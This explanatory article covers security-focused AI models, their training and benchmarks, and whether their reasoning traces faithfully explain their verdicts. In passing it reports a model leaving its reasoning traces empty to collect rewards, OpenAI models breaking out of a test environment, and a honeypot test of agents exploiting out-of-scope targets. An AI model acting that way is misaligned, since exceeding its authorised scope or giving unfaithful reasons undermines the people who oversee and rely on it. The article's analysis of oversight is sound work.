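# Security-focused AI models and whether their internal reasoning can be inspected

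## What a security-focused AI model is and how one is built

A security-focused AI model is one that a developer has trained further, or released in a special version, for cybersecurity tasks. It might judge whether program code contains a flaw that an attacker could use, or whether a script is malicious. Organisations use such models to search their own software for weaknesses, to sort through alerts and reports about attackers, and increasingly to carry out test attacks that a system's owner has agreed to. The model's final answer on a case, such as "vulnerable", "malicious" or "anomalous", is called its verdict.

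Most recent security-focused AI models are large language models, neural networks that learn from large quantities of text to predict what comes next. Many now write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers point to this trace when they promise that users can check a model's verdict. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that the transparent reasoning of the model they built at the networking company Cisco lets security professionals audit its logic. Whether anyone can inspect what produced a verdict depends on the network and its training.

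### The work these models do

Vulnerability detection means reading source code and deciding whether it contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a program written in C sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copies in whatever the user typed without checking the length. A 200-character name would overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker could craft one that gives them control of the program. A good detector labels this code vulnerable and identifies the line that copies the name. Detection is difficult because the same line is harmless if another part of the program has already limited the length, and that part may be in a different file.

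In script and malware classification, the input is a program, such as one found in an email attachment, and the analyst wants to know its purpose. Attackers often hide the working part of a script as encoded text that the script decodes and runs. System administrators sometimes do the same for legitimate reasons, so encoding alone is weak evidence that a script is malicious.

Threat intelligence is the study of which attackers are active, which flaws they use and what they do once inside a network. Much of the work is reading reports and translating them into shared vocabularies. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number. CVE-2026-15903, for example, is a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that an OpenAI model found and Google fixed, as Shivam reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as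 AI cyber breaches surge* (2026). The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistake that cause such flaws. The overlong-name flaw described above falls under CWE-787, writing outside the bounds of a block of memory. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' methods, from phishing emails to password theft, which the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed intrusions.

In log anomaly detection, a model searches the records that computers keep of logins, file transfers and running programs. There may be millions of lines a day, nearly all of them harmless, and the model has to pick out the few that do not fit, such as those showing a backup program's account logging in from abroad and reading the payroll.

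Authorised penetration testing goes further than classification. The owner of a system hires someone to attack it, and the two agree on a scope, the list of machines and services the tester may touch. A model doing this job works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to run next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. If it succeeds, it produces an exploit, a working program or sequence of actions that uses a flaw to gain access. An attacker would want the same thing, and this overlap explains much of how the large AI companies train and sell their security models.

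### What happens inside the model

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a fixed series of steps. For example, Cisco built its security model from Llama-3.1-8B, a general transformer model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The C statement `strcpy(buf, input);`, which copies text without checking its length, becomes several tokens. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B) that at first represents only that token. This list, called the residual stream, is the model's running internal state, and every layer of the network reads from it and adds to it.

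Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of them does two things. It first applies a set of attention heads, 32 per layer. An attention head gives a weight to each position up to the current one and copies over a mixture of information in proportion to those weights. At the position of `buf`, a head could bring in the size of the buffer from the line, some way above, that declared it. After the heads comes a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which transforms the state at one position without looking at any other. Once the buffer's size and the unchecked copy are both represented at the same position, a feed-forward block could combine them into something that counts towards "vulnerable". Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes:

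state after attention = state before + sum of the head outputs

state after the layer = state after attention + feed-forward output

Both steps are additions, so the final state is the sum of what the components added to it. Researchers who want to know which component was responsible for a verdict can start by separating that sum into its terms. The numbers the network computes along the way, in the residual stream and inside the components, are its activations. Unlike the parameters, they differ for every input.

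At the end the model turns the state at the last position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 in this case, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a case with two possible verdicts, only two of the scores matter much, and experimenters usually take the difference between them as the decision score:

*d* = score("vulnerable") − score("safe")

If those two are the only answers allowed, the probability of "vulnerable" is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A decision score of 0 means a 50% probability, a score of 2 means about 88%, and a score of −2 means about 12%. The score is useful because it captures small effects, such as when deleting a comment from the code might lower *d* from 3.1 to 1.4 without changing the printed verdict.

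A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes a reasoning trace before its verdict, that trace is therefore part of the input when it generates the verdict. The attention heads can use the trace, but they can also use the original code instead.

### Cisco's recipe

Foundation-Sec is a family of open-weight models, so anyone can download and examine their parameters. Foundation AI, a research group at Cisco, published a technical report on each model. Together, the reports fully describe how to turn a small general model into a security-focused one, which takes three stages after Meta's original training.

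*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, continued pretraining. The model keeps learning to predict the next token, as Llama had already been trained to do, but on security text only. Such text is scarce. Security models had typically used fewer than 2 billion tokens, while similar projects in other fields often use tens or hundreds of billions. The Cisco team therefore ran its own web crawler, which started from a list of security sites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance test. The first test, a list of about 800 security terms, let through too many unrelated pages, so the team labelled 26,000 documents with a Google model and trained a small transformer on them to classify pages. This classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924 (a measure that combines missed pages and false alarms,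 with 1 as perfect).

Ordinary quality filters worked poorly on security text. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, keeps pages that a language classifier rates as English above a threshold of 0.65, and CVE descriptions would fail because they are full of abbreviations and fragments. Several of the team's own filters also rejected pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases, so the team dropped most of those filters. Of more than 4 TiB of raw data, just under 25 GiB of clean text remained, about 0.6%. The team removed duplicate paragraphs and personal information but repeated good material on attackers' methods.

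The two main reports disagree on how much text this came to. Kassianik and colleagues count 5.1 billion tokens, while Yang and colleagues, writing later about the reasoning model, give 8 billion. The lower figure is the better one to use because it comes from the report that documents the collection and fits the 25 GiB, at roughly five bytes per token.

Continued pretraining improved scores on some security tests but not others. Accuracy at matching a vulnerability to its CWE category rose from 63.0% for plain Llama-3.1-8B to 72.0%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. On CyberMetric, a test of knowledge from security standards and publications, accuracy stayed at 84.8%. On SecBench, another broad security test, it fell from 73.5% to 72.3%, about the size of the variation between runs. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering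 many academic subjects, fell by 2.4 points. Further training can make a model worse at things it used to do well, and some security training introduces failures that the original model did not have.

After the first stage, the model has been trained on a large amount of security text but does not reliably follow instructions. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains it to imitate example responses. Yang and colleagues assembled about two million examples, each a prompt with a finished response, and trained the model for three passes over them to make those responses more probable. Each response gives its reasoning first, between a pair of tags, and then the answer. Over a quarter of the examples concern security, including questions on CVEs, CWEs and ATT&CK. Mathematics and programming make up about a third, and the rest covers general instruction-following, conversation, science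 and safety. An automated pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the data. The model therefore learned the style of reasoning that a Cisco customer reads largely from another language model's output, and that style may not match how any security analyst works.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answer: for a CVE whose CWE category is on record, it only has to compare two numbers. The team used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes five responses, and the checking program gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. In the standard form of the algorithm, the training signal for response *i* is its advantage over the group:

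*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

If two of the five responses are right, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. Training then makes every token in the right responses, including the reasoning, more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from the version produced by the second stage.

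The team had to adjust the training method to make this work on mixed data. The model tended to produce long stretches of gibberish on tasks where it was weak, and if every token in a batch counts equally, a failed response of 4,000 tokens has forty times the weight of a sound answer of 100. Averaging within each response first, as the original GRPO does, corrected this, as did a later variant called Dr. GRPO. The team also had to add a penalty for malformed responses, because rewarding only the final answer had led the model to leave its reasoning traces empty or nonsensical.

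Cisco also makes a conversational assistant without reasoning traces, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe training it from the same security-trained base, first on supervised examples and then with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses in which one is preferable. They chose not to teach the model new security facts at this point because earlier research had linked new knowledge in fine-tuning to more invented answers, and because they had noticed that large amounts of security data made their own test results harder to interpret. By contrast, the second stage of the reasoning model's training included more than half a million security examples.

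### What the training bought

Yang and colleagues compared the finished reasoning model with 18 others on ten security benchmarks. The most informative comparison is with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model from the same Llama line with about nine times as many parameters and no special security training. Scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
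|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Prediction | CWE category of recent vulnerabilities | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| CTIBench-RCM | CWE category of a vulnerability | 75.3 | 68.4 |
| CTIBench-VSP | Severity of a vulnerability | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | Threat intelligence questions | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| CTIBench-ATE | Attack techniques in a description | 49.1 | 51.9 |
| SecEval | Broad security knowledge | 84.8 | 90.6 |
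| MMLU-Security | Broad security knowledge | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| CyberMetric-2000 | Security standards and publications | 84.3 | 93.0 |
| CTI-Reasoning | Questions that need several linked steps | 41.1 | 50.7 |
| SecBench | Broad security knowledge | 72.5 | 84.2 |

The small model is ahead on three tests, level on one and behind on six. Two of its three wins are on the same task, mapping a CVE to its CWE, with different data. It does very well on that task, and also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which scored 72.8% on CTIBench-RCM. However, SecGemini, a security version of Google's Gemini Flash with access to live threat information, scored 86.1% in the table that Kassianik and colleagues compiled a year earlier.

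High scores on public security tests call for some caution, because training data can contain the test questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues checked several training collections and found that Primus-Reasoning, a public set of security reasoning examples, contained between 75% and 92% of the CTIBench-RCM questions, depending on the detection method. Its makers had built it from CTIBench tasks and disclosed this. A model trained on that set would do well on the benchmark because it had already seen most of the questions. To address this problem, Cisco's CWE-Prediction test uses the same task with vulnerability entries from 2024 and 2025. The small model's lead on that test is, if anything, larger, which is decent evidence that its skill carries over to vulnerabilities that were not in its training data.

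Cisco designed CTI-Reasoning, a test of 200 questions, for reasoning that links several facts, where an explicit reasoning trace should help most. Training did help: the model scored 41.1%, compared with 36.4% for the version without traces and 33.5% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But it still scored below Phi-4, a general Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters (44.4%), and far below GPT-5 (64.3%). When a user reads the model's trace on a multi-step question, the answer that follows will more often than not be wrong.

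Other small security models follow parts of the same recipe. Lily-Cybersecurity was trained on 22,000 hand-written conversations, without the continued pretraining. Primus was trained on a security corpus of about 2 billion tokens. DeepHat, formerly WhiteRabbitNeo, is uncensored so that it will help with offensive work. Helping with such work has become central to how OpenAI builds its security models.

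### Specialised versions of frontier models

A company that already has one of the most capable general models has to deal with the model's refusals to help with security work, not a lack of basic knowledge such as what a buffer overflow is. Requests to write an exploit look alike whether they come from a security tester or an attacker, so restrictions that stop attackers also block testers. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates.

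OpenAI has responded with a series of models with "Cyber" in the name, four of them in 2026. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company trains these models both to improve specialised skills and to refuse less on tasks that could help attackers as well as defenders. A heading in OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber as "pairing capability with permissiveness". Only vetted customers get access, through a programme called Daybreak. The programme has had two tiers since OpenAI published *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general models for code review, malware analysis and similar work, while Daybreak Red gives access to the models that OpenAI trained specifically for security.

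OpenAI gave its August model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a set of requests that involved chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and escalating privileges. By Shivam's account, it completed 95% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built from, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% with approved access through Daybreak Blue. Nearly all of the added permissiveness on these requests therefore came from further training rather than approved access.

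GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, followed on 5 November 2026. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. The limit on scope matters because training a model to find such vulnerabilities makes it more dangerous. Under its own risk framework, OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for its predecessor. At launch, the model was available only to selected Daybreak Red customers. It runs only on OpenAI's systems, so outsiders cannot inspect its internals as they can Foundation-Sec's.

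The main published measure of capability is the score on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a known vulnerability and has to produce a working exploit against a remote target. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber on real software. It found 81 previously unreported flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. It also produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, compared with 166 for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol in an earlier study with the same testing system.

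Most of these comparisons mix two changes, because GPT-6 Cyber is built on a newer model and has had more security training than the models it is compared with. Comparing it with GPT-6 Astra isolates the effect of the training. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a test of website penetration testing, while Astra found 32%, which is a moderate gain in skill. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra, running through Daybreak Blue, refused them all, so that gap mostly reflects willingness. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most of the security tasks Astra did attempt, so the training did more than remove refusals.

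The ExploitGym Honeypot tests whether a model stays in scope. A honeypot is a decoy, in this case a service outside the permitted target that the model could exploit but should leave alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the test under obeying restrictions. The test places the decoy in difficult ExploitGym problems, where a stuck agent has the most to gain from a shortcut. GPT-6 Cyber left the decoy alone in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in all runs with them. GPT-5.6 Cyber left it alone in 94.49% of runs without the instructions. At these rates, 10,000 runs without instructions would produce about 7 violations by GPT-6 Cyber and 551 by GPT-5.6 Cyber.

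This is a large improvement, but the test conditions were not entirely new to the model. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the model's training included a simulation of an incident that summer in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. That training may have raised the Honeypot score, which measures only outcomes. A model that stays within its scope because it respects the limit would get the same 99.93% as one that does so because the set-up resembles its training. Telling them apart requires some way to examine how the model reached its choice.

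### Where the category ends

Skill alone does not make a model security-focused. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one of the two strongest systems tested, with 157 working exploits against 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Mythos is a general model. Anthropic restricts who may use it because of what it can do, and the restrictions are not evidence of special training. It would count as security-focused if Anthropic trained it further for security work or released a version of it for that purpose.

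Programmes that lift a general model's restrictions for approved users are harder to classify. Anthropic's Glasswing gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, and Shao reports that Google's Fairwind programme offers defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Removing a filter that sits around a model leaves its parameters unchanged, so the network processes a given input exactly as before. For the purpose of inspection, such a product is the same as the general model, even if one could fairly call it a special version. If the maker has changed the parameters to reduce refusals, as OpenAI did for its Cyber series, there is a different network to examine.

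A general model with a security prompt is not a security-focused model either. Many companies instruct an ordinary assistant to act as a malware analyst and paste in the script they want checked. The instruction is part of the input, so it changes the model's activations and may well change its verdict, but the parameters stay the same and its effect ends with the conversation. Experiments on such set-ups are still relevant to security-focused models, which share the architecture and often the same parent model, but they cannot reveal anything that the security training added.

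At the other end of the scale, a security-focused model can be a small detector with a single task, such as a network of a few hundred million parameters trained to label C functions as vulnerable or safe. Kassianik and colleagues say that fragmented, task-specific tools still dominate the field. A detector of this kind usually outputs only a decision score. It writes no reasoning trace, so anyone who wants to know why it flagged a function has to work from the input, the activations and the score.

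## Why security work needs reasons as well as verdicts

Someone who receives only a verdict can accept it, ignore it or do the analysis again. Yang and colleagues, who built Foundation-Sec, argue that in security work the "how" and "why" of a conclusion often matter as much as the conclusion. They imagine a model that matches evidence of an intrusion to the correct ATT&CK technique but gives faulty reasoning. An analyst who believes the reasoning could misread the attacker's tactics and put ineffective defences in place.

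It is an odd example for their purpose, because the harm comes from reading the explanation. An analyst who saw only the verdict would have had the correct technique and no misleading account of it. So reasons help only under certain conditions, and the case for inspecting them is easier to assess as a set of premises:

1. Mistakes are costly in both directions, whether the model misses an attack or raises a false alarm.
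2. Attackers adapt, so a model's accuracy on a test may not carry over to the attacks it meets later.
3. A person who sees the reason for a verdict can catch an error or write the right fix.
4. The reason on show is the one the model used.

Interviews and experiments with security staff support the claims about costs, attackers and the use of reasons fairly well. Whether a model's stated reason is the one it actually used has to be tested on that particular model. The fact that an accurate reason would be useful is not evidence that the model gives one.

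### Costly mistakes and changing attacks

Security staff agree that false alarms and missed attacks both do damage, but they disagree about which is worse. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners, from front-line analysts to managers, about machine-learning tools. The practitioners would throw out a tool that raised too many false alarms. They were more tolerant of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that has found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. In *TitanCA*, they also say that developers who get too many warnings start to ignore the tool.

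They therefore score their system with F0.3, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision (the share of warnings that are right) than to recall (the share of real flaws that the system finds). With precision *P* and recall *R*, the general formula is:

*F*_β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has the same F1 score, 0.64, as one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9. But the first has an F0.3 of 0.84, while the second has 0.52.

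Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, heard the opposite about language models when they interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Most wanted a model to err towards false alarms. Their greatest fear was that a real attack would slip through because an analyst had trusted the model too much. The disagreement makes sense because the tools do different jobs. A code scanner adds warnings to a queue that people read, so its false alarms use up their attention. A model that sorts alerts can close a case as safe, and nobody may look at it again.

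Because attackers change their methods, a good test score is informative only for a limited time. One manager in Mink and colleagues' study estimated that a hand-written detection rule lasts 30 to 90 days and a machine-learning model perhaps three to six months. Zhang and colleagues report that a detector's score on data similar to its training data poorly predicts its performance on real code. However, one of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees said that the attacks their organisation faced had stayed largely the same for five to ten years.

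Phishing emails still try to get people to type in their passwords, but the wording changes, and a detector that relies on the wording will fail when it does. A user who can see that the detector relies on wording can predict the failure before an attacker exploits it, but only if the explanation describes what the detector actually relied on.

### What people do with a reason

One part of TitanCA writes out its reasoning before it classifies a function as vulnerable or not. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when it flagged a function correctly but gave an irrelevant reason, the developer saw that the explanation was wrong and dismissed the whole warning. They think this can do more damage than a wrong verdict. For example, the program from the previous section copies a user's name into 64 bytes of memory. If a model flags the right function but its explanation is that the program displays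 the name on a web page without cleaning it first, a developer who knows that the program has no web page will close the warning without fixing the overflow.

The team that built the tool says that training the model on pairs of sound and misleading explanations led developers to drop fewer valid warnings, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because the explanation is the part of a warning that a busy developer can check. The harm from flawed reasoning depends on how often it accompanies correct verdicts, which researchers can measure by comparing the reasoning with the code.

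Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security staff, who wanted explanations mainly for two reasons. Ten wanted to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the attack. One manager compared machine learning to a car's check-engine light, which leaves the driver to work out what is wrong. The researchers showed each person four kinds of explanation, such as a list of the features that mattered most or a set of similar past cases, and between 14 and 16 people thought each kind would help. These were first reactions to examples, and people may like an explanation without making better decisions with it. Some interviewees also worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

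### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Cisco's training run shows why nobody should assume that a model's written reasoning produces its answers. The model often answered correctly after an empty reasoning trace. In the example Yang and colleagues give, the trace was the single word "No", whatever the question. Those answers cannot have depended on written reasoning, because the traces contained none. The penalty that fixed the problem checks that the reasoning is present and is not too short or repetitive, but not that it is true or that the answer depends on it. The finished model writes traces that look like reasoning, but researchers still have to test whether those traces produce its verdicts.

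Reasoning is correct if its claims about the code, script or log are true and support the verdict. It is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the model's output. A detector might flag a function because its name resembles those of vulnerable functions in its training data, then write an accurate account of the missing length check. That correct but unfaithful reasoning would help a developer fix the flaw, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict what the detector will do after a programmer renames the function. Reasoning can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a model misreads a line and its explanation includes the misreading, which is the kind of mistake an analyst most needs to see.

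TitanCA's training method rewards explanations whose logic fits the correct label. It could therefore produce a model that gives excellent reasons for verdicts it reached in some other way, which would matter to some readers but not others.

### Four users and what each one needs

A security analyst has to decide within minutes whether an alert is a real attack. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant there. The assistant used a general open-weight model. It looked up suspicious addresses in several databases, worked out which device and person had contacted them, and drafted a report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts.

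At first the assistant reported its look-up results as text. The text was correct, but the analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. They used the assistant on three alerts in more than four weeks. The researchers then had it attach a screenshot of each database page. Use rose to 48% of all alerts in the last four weeks, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports. The researchers also changed the report layout during this period, and the analysts had always put screenshots in their reports, so some of the increase probably came from saving them clerical work.

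The analysts asked the assistant for raw evidence six times and for an explanation once. They could already read every reasoning step on the screen, but the model could make up text, whereas it could not produce images. On one alert, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any look-up, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from. One analyst said that seeing the path to a conclusion would increase their trust. In practice, the analysts mostly used the assistant to gather evidence. They reused its text in 91% of reports but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of the alerts. For this job, evidence that an analyst can check at a glance matters more than a faithful account of the model's workings.

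The analysts of financial transactions interviewed for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) similarly wanted explanations they could easily check against other data. One worked much faster after giving up on explanations that made no sense.

A developer who has to patch a flaw needs to know which line is wrong and why, because the fix depends on the cause. A correct explanation is enough for this, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict. Little is known about how well ordinary developers use such explanations. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool for beginner and intermediate developers, but security experts evaluated it.

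An auditor, or a company deciding whether to buy a model, wants to know how it will handle future cases, and so whether it relies on something that an attacker can change or that will be absent from their own network. Correct explanations of past verdicts cannot show this unless they are also faithful to how the model reached those verdicts. Commercial interests complicate matters, because vendors use explanations to persuade. One researcher told Mink and colleagues that showing evidence makes results more convincing to customers, and a manager wanted to be able to hide parts of an explanation that might reveal trade secrets. Buyers also want to know who will be held responsible for a mistake. A security chief whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed asked whether it would be the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor, and had no answer.

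The worker whose activity a model flags is in the weakest position. Researchers have interviewed the people who use these tools much more than the people the tools flag, though a flagged person may know the one fact that settles the case. The university's assistant rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 were caused by a service that makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often use such services, but the assistant's databases didn't contain that fact.

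An accountant might copy 4,000 files at midnight because a manager asked for them, and a security model might flag the activity. The accountant can clear this up only after learning which records caused the alert. The explanation also needs to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually triggered the alert. If the model reacted to something irrelevant, such as the country the accountant was visiting, an accurate description of the file copying would hide that. However, security teams have a reason to withhold these details, because a guilty employee could use them to avoid detection next time.

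### Checking a finding by running it

A tester can confirm many software flaws without any explanation from the model, by writing a proof of concept, a small program or input that triggers the suspected flaw. To check a memory error in a browser, the tester builds a version of the browser that stops whenever it reads or writes memory it should not touch, then opens a web page designed to cause the error. If the browser stops at the suspected line, the flaw is real, however the model came to suspect it. The working exploits that GPT-6 Cyber produced are convincing for the same reason, although outsiders cannot examine the model. The objection is right about flaws like these, because a reproducible crash is better evidence than any explanation.

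Testing a patch is less conclusive, because a patch can pass the visible tests without removing the cause of the flaw. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) calls such a patch a "fake fix". Suppose the test for the 64-byte overflow sends a name of 200 characters. A patch that rejects names longer than 100 characters passes the test, but a name of 90 characters still overflows. The paper's remedy is to run hidden tests that attack the same flaw in other ways.

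In a pilot, eight doctoral students wrote 16 patches by hand and 16 with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. The researchers expected more fake fixes with the model's help. They found two among the handwritten patches and none among the model-assisted ones, far too few to support a conclusion either way. A correct explanation is still useful because it suggests which tests to write. Someone who reads that the memory holds 64 bytes and that nothing limits the copy will think of trying 65 characters.

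Other verdicts cannot be checked by running something. If a model reports that an employee is collecting customer records to sell, replaying the downloads confirms that they happened, but not why the employee made them. Attributing an attack to a particular group is difficult for the same reason. Investigators can run the attackers' software and watch what it does, but this doesn't prove who sent it, since one group can copy another's tools.

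A "safe" verdict is the most common case in which a reviewer needs the model's reasons. A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attempt to write one is only weak evidence that the program is safe. Without a mathematical proof about the program, the reviewer can check only the evidence the model considered and the reasoning it gave.

### Explanations and misplaced trust

People are also most likely to go along with a model when it wrongly says something is safe. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's phishing assistant with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and their pay depended partly on accuracy. One group of 52 worked without the assistant. Another group of 56 saw its verdict on each email and could open a file with a short reason.

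The assistant had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. To make a false "safe" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, such as one posing as a message from Microsoft 365, labelled it safe and attached the assistant's reason for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. 54% of the assisted analysts got those emails wrong, compared with 48% of those working alone. Analysts seem to have investigated when the assistant warned them, but moved on when it called an email safe.

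The trial cannot show how much of this was due to the explanation. The verdict was on the main screen, while the reason was in a separate file that an analyst might never have opened. The assisted group also saw the emails labelled safe at the end of the queue, whereas the other group saw all the emails in random order. But the trial offers some evidence on whether people can recognise a model's real reasons. Nearly half of the analysts accepted the false "safe" verdicts, even though the attached reasons came from different emails and had played no part in judging the ones on screen.

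Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the assistant classifies as safe, and the product already closes those emails automatically. This saves a lot of time, but no analyst reads the reason for a "safe" verdict. If the assistant caught 80% of malicious emails, the rate simulated in the experiment, one in five malicious emails would go through without anyone looking.

The form of an explanation may affect how carefully people read it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four forms in an experiment with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each form. One form, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats.

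| Explanation shown with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of prose | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence score with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

People were fastest with prose explanations, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans still recommends prose as the main form for junior analysts, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Each percentage covers only 96 decisions, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can suggest that some forms work better than others but cannot show that any of them is better than a verdict alone.

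Research outside security, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), suggests that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Effort also mattered in an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The screenshots in the university study made checking easy. A plausible paragraph about a phishing email is harder to check because the reader still has to examine the email itself.

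Expertise may offer some protection against over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it in studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a realistic task, and they still missed far more threats when the assistant labelled an email safe.

Practitioners are aware of the danger. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews, and a few people admitted that they did not always check a model's output. Many wanted to see reasoning and sources to help them check it, while others pointed out that a language model can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer. The researchers propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's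 help. They would vary whether the model's output includes reasoning, sources or a confidence score. If some of the verdicts were wrong, as in Bono's trial, the results would show whether a written reason helps analysts notice the mistake or makes them more likely to accept it.

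## Kinds of inspection and the access each one needs

A vendor who calls a model's reasoning transparent could mean any of five things: users can see a reasoning trace, the trace sounds plausible, its claims are correct, it is faithful to whatever produced the verdict, or it is monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect some property of the model's behaviour. A trace can have some of these properties and lack others. Anyone who has the script and the trace can check whether the claims are correct, but some tests of faithfulness need the model's parameters, which the maker of a closed model keeps private.

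### Five properties in one case

In an invented example, a security model reads a script attached to an email about an unpaid invoice. The script, written in the Windows command language PowerShell, downloads a program from an unfamiliar address and sets it to start at every login. The model's trace describes both actions, and its verdict is "malicious". However, a single command name decided the verdict. The command, `Invoke-Expression`, runs text as code, and attackers often use it, but so do some administrators. The decision score is 3.0, a 95% probability of "malicious". Replacing the name with `iex`, PowerShell's built-in short form, doesn't change what the script does, but it lowers the score to −1.2, or 23%.

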